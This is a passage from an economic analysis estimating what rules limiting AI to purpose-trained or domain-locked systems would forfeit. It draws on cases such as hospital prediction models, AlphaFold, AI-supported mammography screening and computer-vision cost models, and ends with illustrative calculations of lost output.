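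Training the 1-billion-parameter model cost about $180,000, which a large hospital system can afford. By the usual rule of thumb, the training took about 2 × 10²¹ operations, a five-thousandth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. Costs continue after training, because the predictions get worse as the notes become more recent than the training data. A small hospital might be able to use a model fine-tuned at another hospital instead. When the researchers tested Lang1 on patients in Boston, fine-tuning on NYU's records worked almost as well as fine-tuning on records from Boston.

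Models trained for a narrow task can still be unreliable. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a sepsis model that hospitals were already using when outside researchers measured its AUROC at 63 per cent. Stanford HAI's *Why zero shot clinical predictions are risky* warns that models trained to generate patients' records may rely on administrative shortcuts such as discharge codes.

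*Position* (Wasi, 2026) nevertheless argues mathematically that medicine requires specialised systems. It treats a general model's risk as *T* × (1 − *P*) × *C*, where *T* is the number of tasks, *P* is accuracy and *C* is the cost of an error. A specialist does one task, so its risk is only (1 − *P*) × *C*. The paper concludes that the general model becomes vastly more dangerous as *C* rises.

The argument fails because a hospital that gave up its general model would need *T* specialist models to do the same work, so *T* cancels out. The cost of an error also cancels because it is the same for both. That leaves only the claim that specialist models are more accurate, which Wasi assumes. Lang1 supports that claim for hospital prediction, but a hospital would have to test it separately for each task.

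Nobody can yet put a value on Lang1's advantage. A better prediction saves money only if someone acts on it, such as by arranging a home visit or correcting a claim before it goes to the insurer. Jiang and colleagues evaluated the predictions but did not measure what the hospital did with them.

### Protein structures

AlphaFold is a clearer case of a purpose-trained system that no general-purpose model rivals. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape by experiment often took a year or more. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on shapes that laboratories had already worked out, and the system predicts the shape of a new protein from its amino acid sequence.

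A general language model cannot directly replace AlphaFold, which predicts the positions of thousands of atoms in space. Most of what people have written about proteins doesn't include those positions. A chatbot could run AlphaFold for a biologist and explain the result, but the prediction would still come from AlphaFold.

In *AlphaFold* (2025), Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues report that over 3 million researchers in more than 190 countries have used the free database of more than 200 million predicted protein structures. EMBL-EBI, the European institute that runs the database with DeepMind, added millions of protein complexes (groups of proteins that bind together) in March 2026. DeepMind calculates that finding the 200 million structures by experiment would have taken hundreds of millions of years, but this is a poor guide to their value because nobody would have paid for most of those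 experiments.

A more useful analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which Hassabis and colleagues cite, shows that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 per cent more new protein structures found by experiment, and that these were more likely to differ from known ones. AlphaFold may not have caused the whole increase, because productive laboratories may have adopted it sooner. All three rules would preserve AlphaFold, but the value of doing so is hard to estimate, partly because protein structures have no standard price.

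### The Swedish mammography trial

The evidence is much better for breast screening. In many European programmes two radiologists examine every mammogram, although most show no sign of cancer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that radiologists are scarce and that their workload will grow as countries extend screening to more age groups.

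The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could take over part of this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers. The software, Transpara, is a convolutional neural network, a type of model commonly used to recognise patterns in images. It gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and provided advice to the radiologists as they read. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

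Radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and did 44 per cent less reading. In a programme screening 100,000 women, that would mean about 140 more cancers found and 88,000 fewer readings.

Screening also misses some cancers, which then appear before the next appointment. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results on these interval cancers.

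| Result | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12 per cent fall in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the results are consistent with anything from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the software if they could rule out a rise of more than 20 per cent, so it narrowly passed.

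The higher sensitivity reflects roughly 75 more cancers found by screening with AI, but only about 11 fewer that appeared between appointments. Some of the other extra cancers might have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, considers the extra detection a real benefit because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But the trial did not measure unnecessary diagnoses or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez points out, so the reduction in reading is a firmer gain than the extra detection.

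Sánchez reports similar successes for other narrow systems. Software that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40 to 55 per cent in one trial and from 20 to 29 per cent in another. Routine use may also make doctors worse at finding adenomas without the software. In another study, their detection rate without it fell from 28 to 22 per cent after they had used it routinely, though that study had no control group.

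In an older trial of open-ended diagnosis, by contrast, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and doctors without it scored 74, although GPT-4 alone scored 92. Part of the difference probably comes from how hospitals use the tools. In the Swedish trial, the software's score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, so the reduction in readings didn't depend on anyone choosing to consult the software or follow its advice.

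General models, which can now take images as well as text, would have little room to improve on the existing screening tools. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares four purpose-trained systems on data from Norway's screening programme, and all had an AUROC of 92 or 93 per cent. This may be close to the most that software can get from the images alone. Even if a general model did slightly better, screening programmes would lose very little from a ban on using it.

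### Advertising, recommendations and fraud

The largest sums connected with narrow AI come from businesses that used it long before ChatGPT. Meta's annual report for 2024 shows about $160 billion in advertising revenue, which depends on software that predicts what each user will respond to. Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt of Netflix estimated in 2015 that recommendations and personalisation saved the company more than $1 billion a year, mainly by reducing cancellations. Visa said in 2019 that its AI had helped banks prevent about $25 billion of fraud in a year.

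These figures are not comparable to the results of productivity trials, because they don't compare the same work with and without AI. Meta would still sell advertisements if it placed them less well, so only part of its revenue is due to AI, and some of that part would otherwise have gone to newspapers and television. Netflix's estimate measures the benefit to Netflix, but a subscriber who stays may be no better off than one who leaves for a competitor. Banks would have stopped some of the $25 billion of fraud in Visa's figure with simpler checks.

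Purpose-trained systems still affect how the forfeited share should be worded. Suppose general models produce gains of $100 billion a year, a rule would eliminate $40 billion of that, and narrow commercial systems produce another $300 billion. The forfeited share is 40 per cent of the gains from general models but only 10 per cent of the gains from all AI, though the country loses $40 billion either way. A campaigner for the rule could correctly quote the smaller percentage, and an opponent the larger.

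### Mathematics and the return of the generalist

In mathematics, general models have overtaken systems built for the subject. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 of 42 points at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof learned by trial and error to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and the system took up to three days on some of them. AlphaProof was itself partly general, because it started from a pretrained language model.

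A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini scored 35 points on the new problems, working in ordinary English and within the contest's time limit. Google had specially prepared it with extra training in mathematics and a collection of worked solutions. OpenAI reached the same score with an experimental model that it described as general-purpose.

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that an OpenAI language model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May 2026. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in September and released 706 significant results in October. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

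*AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) describes Claude as a large language model, but the proof also depended on a narrow tool. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. These checkers are ordinary software and would be legal under any of the rules.

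As with o3 in programming contests, the newer models used later methods and probably far more computation, so breadth may not have caused their success. Mathematics also seems well suited to narrow training, because a computer can generate problems and check proofs without knowledge of the world. But a company that wants a theorem proved today would choose a general model, and a rule that allowed only purpose-trained systems would remove that option. A ceiling on capability might also remove it, since these results came from some of the strongest models available.

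The economic loss would be small at first, because mathematicians had long assumed the Riemann hypothesis was true and hundreds of papers and books had already explored its consequences. AI had also proved a weaker version earlier in the autumn, which Aaronson thinks already had most of the consequences for number theory. Human experts had worked through that proof by October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Mathematicians are now checking a separate 900-page proof of the full hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, a ban on general models would have delayed a proof of the full hypothesis by months at most.

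Mathematical ability could be worth much more in other work. Williams suggests that solving mathematical problems may resemble the work needed to make AI models more capable. If so, some of the future value lies in the kind of research that ControlAI wants to forbid.

### Scientists who use both kinds

Most scientists who use AI can use both specialised models such as AlphaFold and general-purpose chatbots. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, drew on 15 million conversations with Gemini, an inventory of over 2,600 specialised models and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Scientists used general models to analyse results, write code and prepare papers, and specialised models to make predictions, generate data and classify things within their own fields.

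The scientists estimated that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, about a sixth of a 40-hour week. Their estimates may be as unreliable as those of METR's programmers. They also cover AI of every kind, so they can't be used to work out how much time the scientists would still save without general models.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academics on a special ChatGPT plan. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. A rule that permitted only purpose-trained systems would probably eliminate most of the help with these tasks, for the same reasons as in office writing. If domain-locked products were also legal, a research assistant built on a general model could provide most of it, though a licence for "science" would have to cover nearly every subject.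 Because these scientists had joined a ChatGPT plan, they may rely on chatbots more than their colleagues do.

Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI has helped less with laboratory work than with desk work. According to Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, nearly half of the scientists in Codreanu's survey said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing. Some of what general models produce has to wait for a slower stage, as code waits for review in software firms, so losing the models would reduce finished discoveries by less than the saving of seven hours a week suggests.

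Codreanu and colleagues conclude that general and specialised models are complements, meaning that each is more useful when people also have the other. Under a strict rule, a biologist could still get a protein's structure from AlphaFold, but would have to write the program that compares it with a thousand others without help from a general model, and some biologists would not bother. Assuming that narrow systems would keep their full value would therefore understate the loss, even though the law would not restrict those systems.

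## Computer vision and the cost of building a system for each task

Screening programmes read so many mammograms that even expensive software can pay for itself. Many other visual tasks are just as well defined, but people do them too rarely, or in too many small workplaces, to repay the cost of building a system for each one. A general model can be worth more than a narrow system for these tasks even if it is no more accurate, because its developer has already paid to train it.

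### When a dedicated system pays for itself

The cost of building a system for a task is the task-level fixed cost. A firm pays it once, however often it does the task. Building the system is worthwhile only if

*N* × *w* × *v* > *a* × *F* + *c*.

The left side is the yearly saving in labour. *N* is the number of workers who do the task, *w* is the yearly cost of employing each one, and *v* is the fraction of their time the system would save. The right side is the yearly cost of the system. *F* is the task-level fixed cost, including engineering, labelled examples and training. The factor *a* spreads *F* over the system's life, with interest, and *c* is the yearly cost of running and maintaining it. If the system lasts five years and the interest rate is 5 per cent, *a* is about 0.22, so the system has to save about $220,000 a year for each $1 million spent on building it.

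*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a small bakery. Bakers check their ingredients for spoilage, and a camera with the right software could do this for them. Going by American government data on occupations, these checks make up about 6 per cent of a baker's work. A bakery with five bakers earning $48,000 a year each could therefore save 5 × $48,000 × 0.06, or $14,400 a year.

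Even that is optimistic, because the time saved adds up to three-tenths of one baker's work. This is too little to eliminate a job, so the bakery gains only if its staff do something useful with the extra time.

Svanberg and colleagues put the engineering cost of a vision system at $1,765,000, plus $242,840 a year for maintenance. Over five years that comes to about $631,000 a year, excluding training examples and computing, which is 44 times what the bakery could save. They also consider a bare-bones project with free data and computing, in which a small team only has to adapt an existing model. That would still cost about $159,000 a year, 11 times the saving, so no improvement in accuracy would change the bakery's decision.

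The calculation would change if a supplier built one system and sold it at cost to many bakeries, each of which also spent $3,000 a year on a camera, installation and support.

| Bakeries sharing the system | Yearly cost per bakery | Yearly result per bakery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $634,000 | $620,000 loss |
| 50 | $15,600 | $1,200 loss |
| 100 | $9,300 | $5,100 gain |
| 5,000 | $3,100 | $11,300 gain |

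The system breaks even at 56 bakeries. With thousands of customers, the fixed cost per bakery is close to zero, and the $3,000 that each bakery spends becomes the main expense. If every bakery had different flour and lighting and needed its own labelled photographs, that expense could rise above $14,400, and the system would lose money however many bakeries bought it. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, by some of the same researchers, argues that adapting AI to each business in this way is a large part of AI's cost.

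### How much visual work was worth automating

Svanberg and colleagues made this comparison for 414 visual tasks in American businesses, such as inspecting products on an assembly line. They asked people who knew the jobs how accurate a worker had to be, estimated the cost of training a system to that standard, and compared that cost with the wages that firms of different sizes paid for the task. At the prices of the time, individual firms would have found it worthwhile to automate tasks that accounted for 23 per cent of the wages paid for visual work. If one system per task could serve the whole country, the figure would be 88 per cent.

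Scale matters so much because most firms are small and most visual tasks take up little of a worker's day. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work by itself. With minimal costs, individual firms would still have found it worthwhile to automate only 49 per cent of this work.

The engineering cost is the weakest part of the estimate. Svanberg and colleagues take it from one case study, of a system that made forecasts from data over time rather than recognising images, and apply it to every task. Coding agents have probably also made such projects cheaper since then. But when the researchers varied their cost assumptions one at a time, including cutting engineering costs by four-fifths, the 23 per cent estimate never rose above 33 per cent.

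Their method also allows only for replacing the worker on a task completely. A firm might instead buy a cheaper, less accurate system and have people deal with the difficult cases. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, add this option. In their model, a task that costs *W* in labour without AI costs

(1 − *δr*) × *W* + *κ*

with it. Here *δ* is the fraction of the task that depends on sight, *r* is the fraction of that visual work the system saves, and *κ* is the cost of the system. Buying it pays if *δrW* is greater than *κ*, which is the bakery's inequality in another form. The difference is that the firm can choose how accurate the system should be. Greater accuracy raises both *r* and *κ*, and the last few percentage points are the most expensive, so firms often do best to stop short of them.

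To estimate *r*, Li and colleagues assume that a worker's time is proportional to the uncertainty the worker has to resolve. For example, sorting a part into one of eight equally common types takes the equivalent of three yes-or-no questions. If software narrows the choice to two types, one question remains, and the worker is assumed to save two-thirds of the time. The assumption is based on experiments in which people took longer to choose when there were more possibilities. It may overstate the savings in real workplaces, because the worker still has to pick up the part and look at it.

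The researchers surveyed 3,778 people about the tasks. They also had GPT-4o estimate how many separate judgements each task involved, and people checked its answers. Finally, they fine-tuned an image model in 80 ways to measure how its errors fell with more examples, more training and a larger model.

They conclude that firms acting alone could profitably automate 10.8 per cent of the labour cost of visual work, mostly by automating tasks in part, and that more than 99.99 per cent of firms would automate nothing. The share of labour cost they could profitably automate would rise to 96.7 per cent if all the firms in an industry group shared systems, and to 99.6 per cent if the whole economy did.

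The result for individual firms fell from 23 per cent in the earlier study to 11 per cent in Li and colleagues' study, although AI did not become less useful in between. Li and colleagues count only the part of each task that depends on sight, which leaves less labour for a system to save, but they use the earlier study's engineering costs. These choices probably explain much of the fall.

In *AI and Scale*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) include the same kind of fixed cost in a model of the whole economy. For each task, a firm pays once to train or fine-tune a system, then pays to run it with every use. They fit the model to how many American firms used computer vision in 2023 and assume that computing keeps getting cheaper. They project that 23 per cent of firms, with 60 per cent of employment, will use computer vision by 2035. (The earlier 23 per cent was a share of wages, so the match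 is a coincidence.) Differences in scale explain about 63 per cent of the variation between tasks in AI's advantage over human workers.

In the model, labour's share of income falls at first, when firms can easily replace workers with AI, and recovers later as substitution becomes harder. The long-range figures are much less certain. The projected rise in output from computer vision by 2075 was about 18 per cent in an abstract on OxTalks, the University of Oxford's events site, but 7 per cent in the March 2026 draft of *AI and Scale*. That draft also attributed three-quarters of the variation between tasks to scale. In every version, fixed costs hold back automation, which is the result that matters for narrow systems.

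### Sharing between firms and sharing between tasks

The jump from 11 to 97 per cent comes from letting firms share systems. Li and colleagues still assume a separate system for each task, so none of the jump comes from generality. A program that only finds spoiled ingredients could serve every bakery in the country, and it would be legal even if the law permitted only purpose-trained systems.

Generality allows one model to do many tasks. The same bakery might also want to check the colour of its loaves, count trays and compare delivery notes with orders. Suppose each job costs it $2,000 a year in labour. A supplier of narrow systems would have to build one for each job and find enough bakeries to pay for it. With a general model that accepts images, the owner could write instructions for each job and test them in an afternoon.

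The owner would still pay something for each task, but much less than *F*. Generality therefore creates value on tasks where the saving is too small to pay for a dedicated system but large enough to pay for setting up a general one. If no supplier would build the narrow version, the retention rate on such a task is zero, even if a narrow system would have been just as accurate. Benchmarks that compare general and narrow systems don't measure this loss, because they only test systems that someone has already built.

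The vision studies suggest the loss might be small. If sharing worked perfectly, narrow systems would be worth building for 88 per cent of visual work by the first estimate and nearly all of it by the second. General models could then add little except on the remaining work.

But sharing does not work perfectly. Svanberg and colleagues cite a report that sellers of business software may close only 20 per cent of their deals. Firms also hesitate to hand over the data a supplier needs, and two jobs with the same official description may need different systems. For example, the researchers' database lists reading X-rays and ultrasound scans as one task, but a program that finds broken bones in X-rays may be useless for finding cancer with ultrasound. In their simulation, automating everything that sharing makes worthwhile would take decades if the scale of shared systems grew by 5 per cent a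 year, but much of it would happen within a decade at 20 per cent.

The list of tasks also omits many of the cases where generality would matter most. It comes from descriptions of established occupations, so it covers work that many people already do for pay. It leaves out an odd job that comes up twice a year in one office, and work that nobody does because it would take too long by hand. All three studies also hold the set of tasks fixed and exclude new products. The figures of 88 and 99.6 per cent are therefore shares of familiar visual work that narrow systems could cover, and these systems might cover much less of everything people would like to use AI for.

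### What a general model still costs to set up

General models do not eliminate the fixed costs of setting up AI for each task. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* gives the example of a bank that wants a customer service chatbot. The bank has to fine-tune a model on its private data and arrange the computing to run it. If only a few customers use the chatbot, it may not be worth the expense, even if it handles each question more cheaply than a person would.

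Svanberg and colleagues describe a manufacturer that wanted software to identify its parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. They doubted that the developer of a general model would ever have enough pictures of one company's parts. Today the manufacturer could give a general model its illustrated catalogue, but someone would still have to test how often the model confused similar parts. The builders of the Los Angeles court assistant likewise used most of their labelled cases for testing.

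Their own cost estimates also assume that the firm starts from an image model that someone else has trained on a broad collection of pictures. Li and colleagues' experiment also started from such a model, one already trained to recognise 500 kinds of object. These models can do little except label pictures, so a regulator might well accept them as purpose-trained. If it did not, every supplier of a narrow vision system would have to train its own model from scratch, and *F* would rise.

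Svanberg and colleagues expect fixed costs to matter less for language than for vision, because language models transfer better between settings and firms already have plenty of text. That makes it cheaper to set up a general model for a new writing task than for a new inspection task. A rule against general models would therefore probably eliminate more small uses in offices than in factories.

Narrow systems are cheaper at high volume. Suppose a narrow inspection system costs $20,000 a year and almost nothing per picture, while a general model costs $500 a year to set up and one cent per picture. The narrow system is cheaper above 1.95 million pictures a year. A factory that photographs every biscuit would lose nothing under a ban on general models. A workshop that photographs 50 castings a day would lose most of what it saves by using a general model, unless a supplier could spread the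 $20,000 over many such workshops.

### How widely people spread their use of AI

How much a narrow-systems regime would lose in this way depends on whether people use general models for a few common tasks or many rare ones. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". People use generative AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers use it. Equitable Growth's summary of the work calls the results the first nationally representative measures of AI use for detailed tasks.

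Shallow adoption makes it harder to sell a narrow product. If 10,000 people do a task but only 3,000 of them want AI for it, the supplier must spread the fixed cost over 3,000. Bick and colleagues also find that AI use varies a great deal among people who do very similar work, so a supplier could not easily predict its customers from their job titles. The supplier of an assistant that people already have for other reasons doesn't need to find a market for each task.

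But a product doesn't need a general model to be used in many occupations. People in hundreds of occupations use the same spelling checker. If nurses, lawyers and builders all use ChatGPT to shorten emails, one email product could serve them all. The need for a general model depends on how many different products it would take to replace the assistant.

Records of conversations with ChatGPT and Claude can make use seem more concentrated than it is. Bick and colleagues warn that researchers who sort such records tend to put too many chats into generic activities that span many occupations. Among the academics on OpenAI's special plan, for instance, reading and writing made up over half of the scientific messages. That share doesn't mean one or two products could serve the market, because a chemist who asks about a reaction and a historian who asks about a treaty are both "reading", and no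 narrow tool would help them both. A supplier can learn from the broad category how often people read, but not how many separate bodies of knowledge the tool would need.

The survey has a milder version of the same problem. According to Equitable Growth, the government database behind it lists roughly 2,000 detailed work activities. One of them, preparing research reports, could cover a report on bus timetables or on a new drug. So 2,000 narrow products would probably not be enough to replace a general assistant, although a few dozen might replace most of what people use it for.

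### Historical ciphers

In 2026 people used general models to solve old ciphers, a task that hardly any company would have built a product for. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped Carter Church, an engineer, decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The work took six hours, and codebreakers had failed to read the letter for over 200 years, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people had solved most of the list with AI since mid-September. Some codebreakers were sorry to see the puzzles solved so easily.

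A company selling a program for this would have had a poor market. There are few famous unsolved ciphers, they work in different ways, and the people who care about them are mostly scholars and hobbyists. Each customer would need the program only until it solved the cipher. OpenAI did not have to consider any of this, because it had built GPT-6 Astra for other purposes.

Large archives are a better market for dedicated systems. La Nación's *La IA al rescate de la historia* (2026) describes a team of cryptologists and linguists who were already using AI on thousands of encrypted documents. A research grant might pay for a dedicated system if many of them used similar codes. The AFP report also mentions AI's use on 10 million pages of Hebrew, enough to justify a system that only read Hebrew manuscripts. A system for a single letter in its own code is harder to justify, even if the software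 would take no more work to build.

A general model can also reduce the cost of building a narrow tool. In *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (2026), Schneier quotes an account of how Carter Leffer asked GPT-6 Astra to try the unbroken messages on a website about Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. The model picked the message that looked most promising and guessed that it contained the place name Rosenow twice in a row. It then wrote a simulator of the machine and a program to search for the settings that would produce this text, and found the key.

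The search program was a narrow tool that would be legal under any of the proposed rules. A skilled programmer could have written it without AI, but spending days or weeks on it to find one message would have been hard to justify. GPT-6 Astra reduced the work enough to make the program worth building for a single use. A strict rule would end such help and so raise *F* for narrow systems too.

The other rules would have mixed effects. If the law also permitted domain-locked deployments, a coding assistant could probably have broken the Enigma message, because most of the work was programming. A historian could also use a product licensed for historical research. But if companies had to apply separately for each new purpose, as they might under ControlAI's licence, the paperwork would add a fixed cost to each task, which they would pay for customer support but not for breaking ciphers.

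If AI capability were capped, people could still try any task, but the model might not be good enough. The historian Benjamin Breen used GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on problems including coded letters from the seventeenth century. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, Breen (2026) expects groups of historians working with the newest models to make numerous advances, and says this was not true as recently as last year. A cap at the 2025 level might therefore have left most of Tomokiyo's list unsolved. The financial loss would have been tiny because nobody was paying for the answers, but a great many uses this small could still add up.

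## Estimating what a narrow-systems regime would forfeit

Nobody has run an experiment on what a whole economy would lose under a narrow-systems regime, so any estimate has to combine evidence from separate occupations. The table lists the main cases. In the last two columns, "measured" means that a study compared a substitute with a general model, "by rule" means that the system that produced the gain would stay legal, and "judged" means that the entry is an informed guess.

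| Work | Measured gain | System behind the gain | Retention if domain-locked products are legal | Retention if only purpose-trained systems are legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short business documents | 40% less time | General chatbot | Near 100% (judged) | About 20% (judged) |
| Mixed office work | 3–9% of the week, saved on email | General model in office software | About 70% (judged) | About 20% (judged) |
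| Consulting exercise | 25% less time | General chatbot | 70–100% (judged) | About 20% (judged) |
| Customer support | 15% more problems solved per hour | General model tuned for support | 100% (by rule) | About 40% (judged) |
| Programming with autocomplete | 26% more pull requests | Code model built from a general one | 100% (by rule) | Near 100% (judged from benchmarks) |
| Programming with agents too | 30% more releases | General models | About 90% (judged) | About a third (judged) |
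| Classifying financial text | No saving measured | Small specialised models | Near 100% (measured on benchmarks) | Near 100% (measured on benchmarks) |
| Financial research | No saving measured | General models with financial tools | Near 100% (judged) | Low (judged) |
| Doctors' questions | Better written plans, no saving measured | General model | Near 100% (judged) | Unknown |
| Legal assignments | 12–28% less time | General model | 88% (measured, roughly) | Unknown |
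| Breast screening | 44% less reading | Purpose-trained system | 100% (by rule) | 100% (by rule) |
| Small, rare tasks | No saving measured | General models | About 10% (judged) | About 5% (judged) |

In the cases from support, finance, medicine and law, a domain-locked product generally does about as well as an open-ended assistant, because it can run on the same kind of model. Such products retain well under 100 per cent of the assistant's value only when one person's work spans many fields, or when a task is too small for anyone to sell a product for it.

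They differ much more about purpose-trained systems. These do well when the possible answers form a short list and thousands of labelled examples exist, as in reading mammograms or classifying the tone of financial news. Drafting a memo meets neither condition. Programming is an exception, because code is as open-ended as prose, yet OpenAI's early code models did as well without general training as with it. This is a reason to be careful with the low guesses in the last column, which are mostly about systems nobody has built, such as a large modern model trained only on court opinions.

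### A formula and an illustrative calculation

The forfeited share combines these cases by weighting each retention rate by the size of the gain it applies to:

*F* = 1 − Σ(*w* × *g* × *r*) / Σ(*w* × *g*)

Here *F* is the forfeited share, not the fixed cost of a vision system as before. For each group of tasks, *w* is its share of wages, *g* is the measured gain and *r* is the retention rate. The numerator is the part of the gain from general models that remains under the rule, and the denominator is the total gain.

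The following numbers are illustrative. The weights describe an imaginary economy containing only work that AI already helps with, and the small tasks are odd jobs that nobody sells a tool for.

| Task group | Weight | Gain | *w* × *g* | *r*, domain-locked products legal | *r*, purpose-trained only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and consulting | 0.5 | 25% | 12.5% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Customer support | 0.1 | 15% | 1.5% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
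| Programming | 0.2 | 26% | 5.2% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Small tasks | 0.2 | 10% | 2.0% | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The total gain is 21.2 per cent of wages. If domain-locked products are legal, 15.1 points remain, so *F* is about 29 per cent. If only purpose-trained systems are legal, 5.8 points remain and *F* is about 73 per cent.

Both results depend mostly on writing and consulting because they supply 59 per cent of the total gain. Each 0.1 change in their retention rate moves *F* by about six percentage points. Raising the domain-locked rate from 0.7 to 0.95 cuts *F* to about 14 per cent, and lowering it to 0.3 raises *F* to about 52 per cent. Losing the entire gain from customer support would raise *F* by only seven points.

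Whether the most important number in the calculation is 0.95 or 0.3 would depend mostly on how broadly officials defined a permitted job in the licence, and less on what AI can do.

The assumed gain in writing and consulting affects the amount lost much more than the forfeited share, *F*. Suppose the gain is 9 per cent, the higher of the two savings in the Microsoft Copilot trial, instead of the 25 per cent from the consulting experiment. *F* falls only from 29 to 28 per cent, because writing's retention rate is close to the average, but the amount lost falls from 6.1 to 3.7 per cent of wages.

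The estimated gain on small tasks is the least well supported of the four because nobody has measured it. If it were 25 per cent instead of 10, *F* would rise to about 36 per cent under the domain-locked rule. The gains in support and programming are increases in output, while the gain in writing is time saved. Converting them all to time saved raises *F* by only about one percentage point.

### From time saved to national output

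Turning *F* into money requires an estimate of the total gain, and economists' estimates differ by a factor of ten. The best-known low estimate, which first circulated in 2024, comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). The paper applies the formula that Merali borrowed, a version of Hulten's theorem that multiplies the share of tasks AI affects by the average cost saving on them.

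Acemoglu's calculation starts from an estimate that AI could help with about 20 per cent of work. He assumes that firms will find it worthwhile to use AI for 23 per cent of that work within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all work. Trials suggest an average saving of about 27 per cent in labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by 14.4 per cent. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives a productivity gain of 0.66 per cent over the decade.

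The 23 per cent is Svanberg and colleagues' estimate for computer vision, where each firm had to pay for a separate system for each task. General language models avoid much of that expense. If firms found it worthwhile to use AI for 88 per cent of the work, as in the same study's case of perfectly shared systems, Acemoglu's forecast would be about 2.5 per cent. In this respect, his actual forecast may be closer to the gain from narrow systems than to the gain that general models make possible.

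Acemoglu's forecast comes to less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. According to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Aghion and Bunel questioned some of the choices behind it and calculated 0.7 points. If the illustrative values of *F* applied to the whole economy, then under Acemoglu's forecast a country would lose about $2 of every $1,000 of yearly output by the end of the decade with the domain-locked rule, and about $5 with the stricter one. Under Aghion and Bunel's, the losses would be about $21 and $53. The choice of forecast therefore affects the estimated loss more than the choice between the two rules.

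Productivity statistics can't yet settle the dispute. A contribution of less than 0.1 points a year would be too small to detect, and even 0.7 points would be hard to separate from the effects of the business cycle. Output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment, an effect that Acemoglu's measure of productivity excludes.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu's forecast omits the most important ways AI could affect the economy, especially research, where wider use of computing-intensive deep learning could double productivity growth. That would make the total gain much larger, but it wouldn't necessarily make *F* larger, because deep learning includes systems like AlphaFold, which would be legal under any of the rules.

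### When tasks hold each other up

The formula adds up tasks as if the value of each were independent of the rest. In a software firm, however, extra code is worth little until someone reviews it. Review here is what economists call a weak link, a task that limits the output of everything around it.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert.

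Jones and Tonetti's model expresses this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, this time between tasks. When *σ* is below 1, every task is essential. If the tasks that account for a share *s* of costs became free and unlimited while the inputs to all the others stayed the same, output would be multiplied by

(1 − *s*)^(−*σ*/(1 − *σ*)).

Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy. With *σ* at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2 per cent. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports another of Jones's illustrations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by 19 per cent. The formula gives that result when *σ* is 0.2. With *σ* at 0.5, output would double, so the 19 per cent figure depends heavily on *σ*, which is hard to measure.

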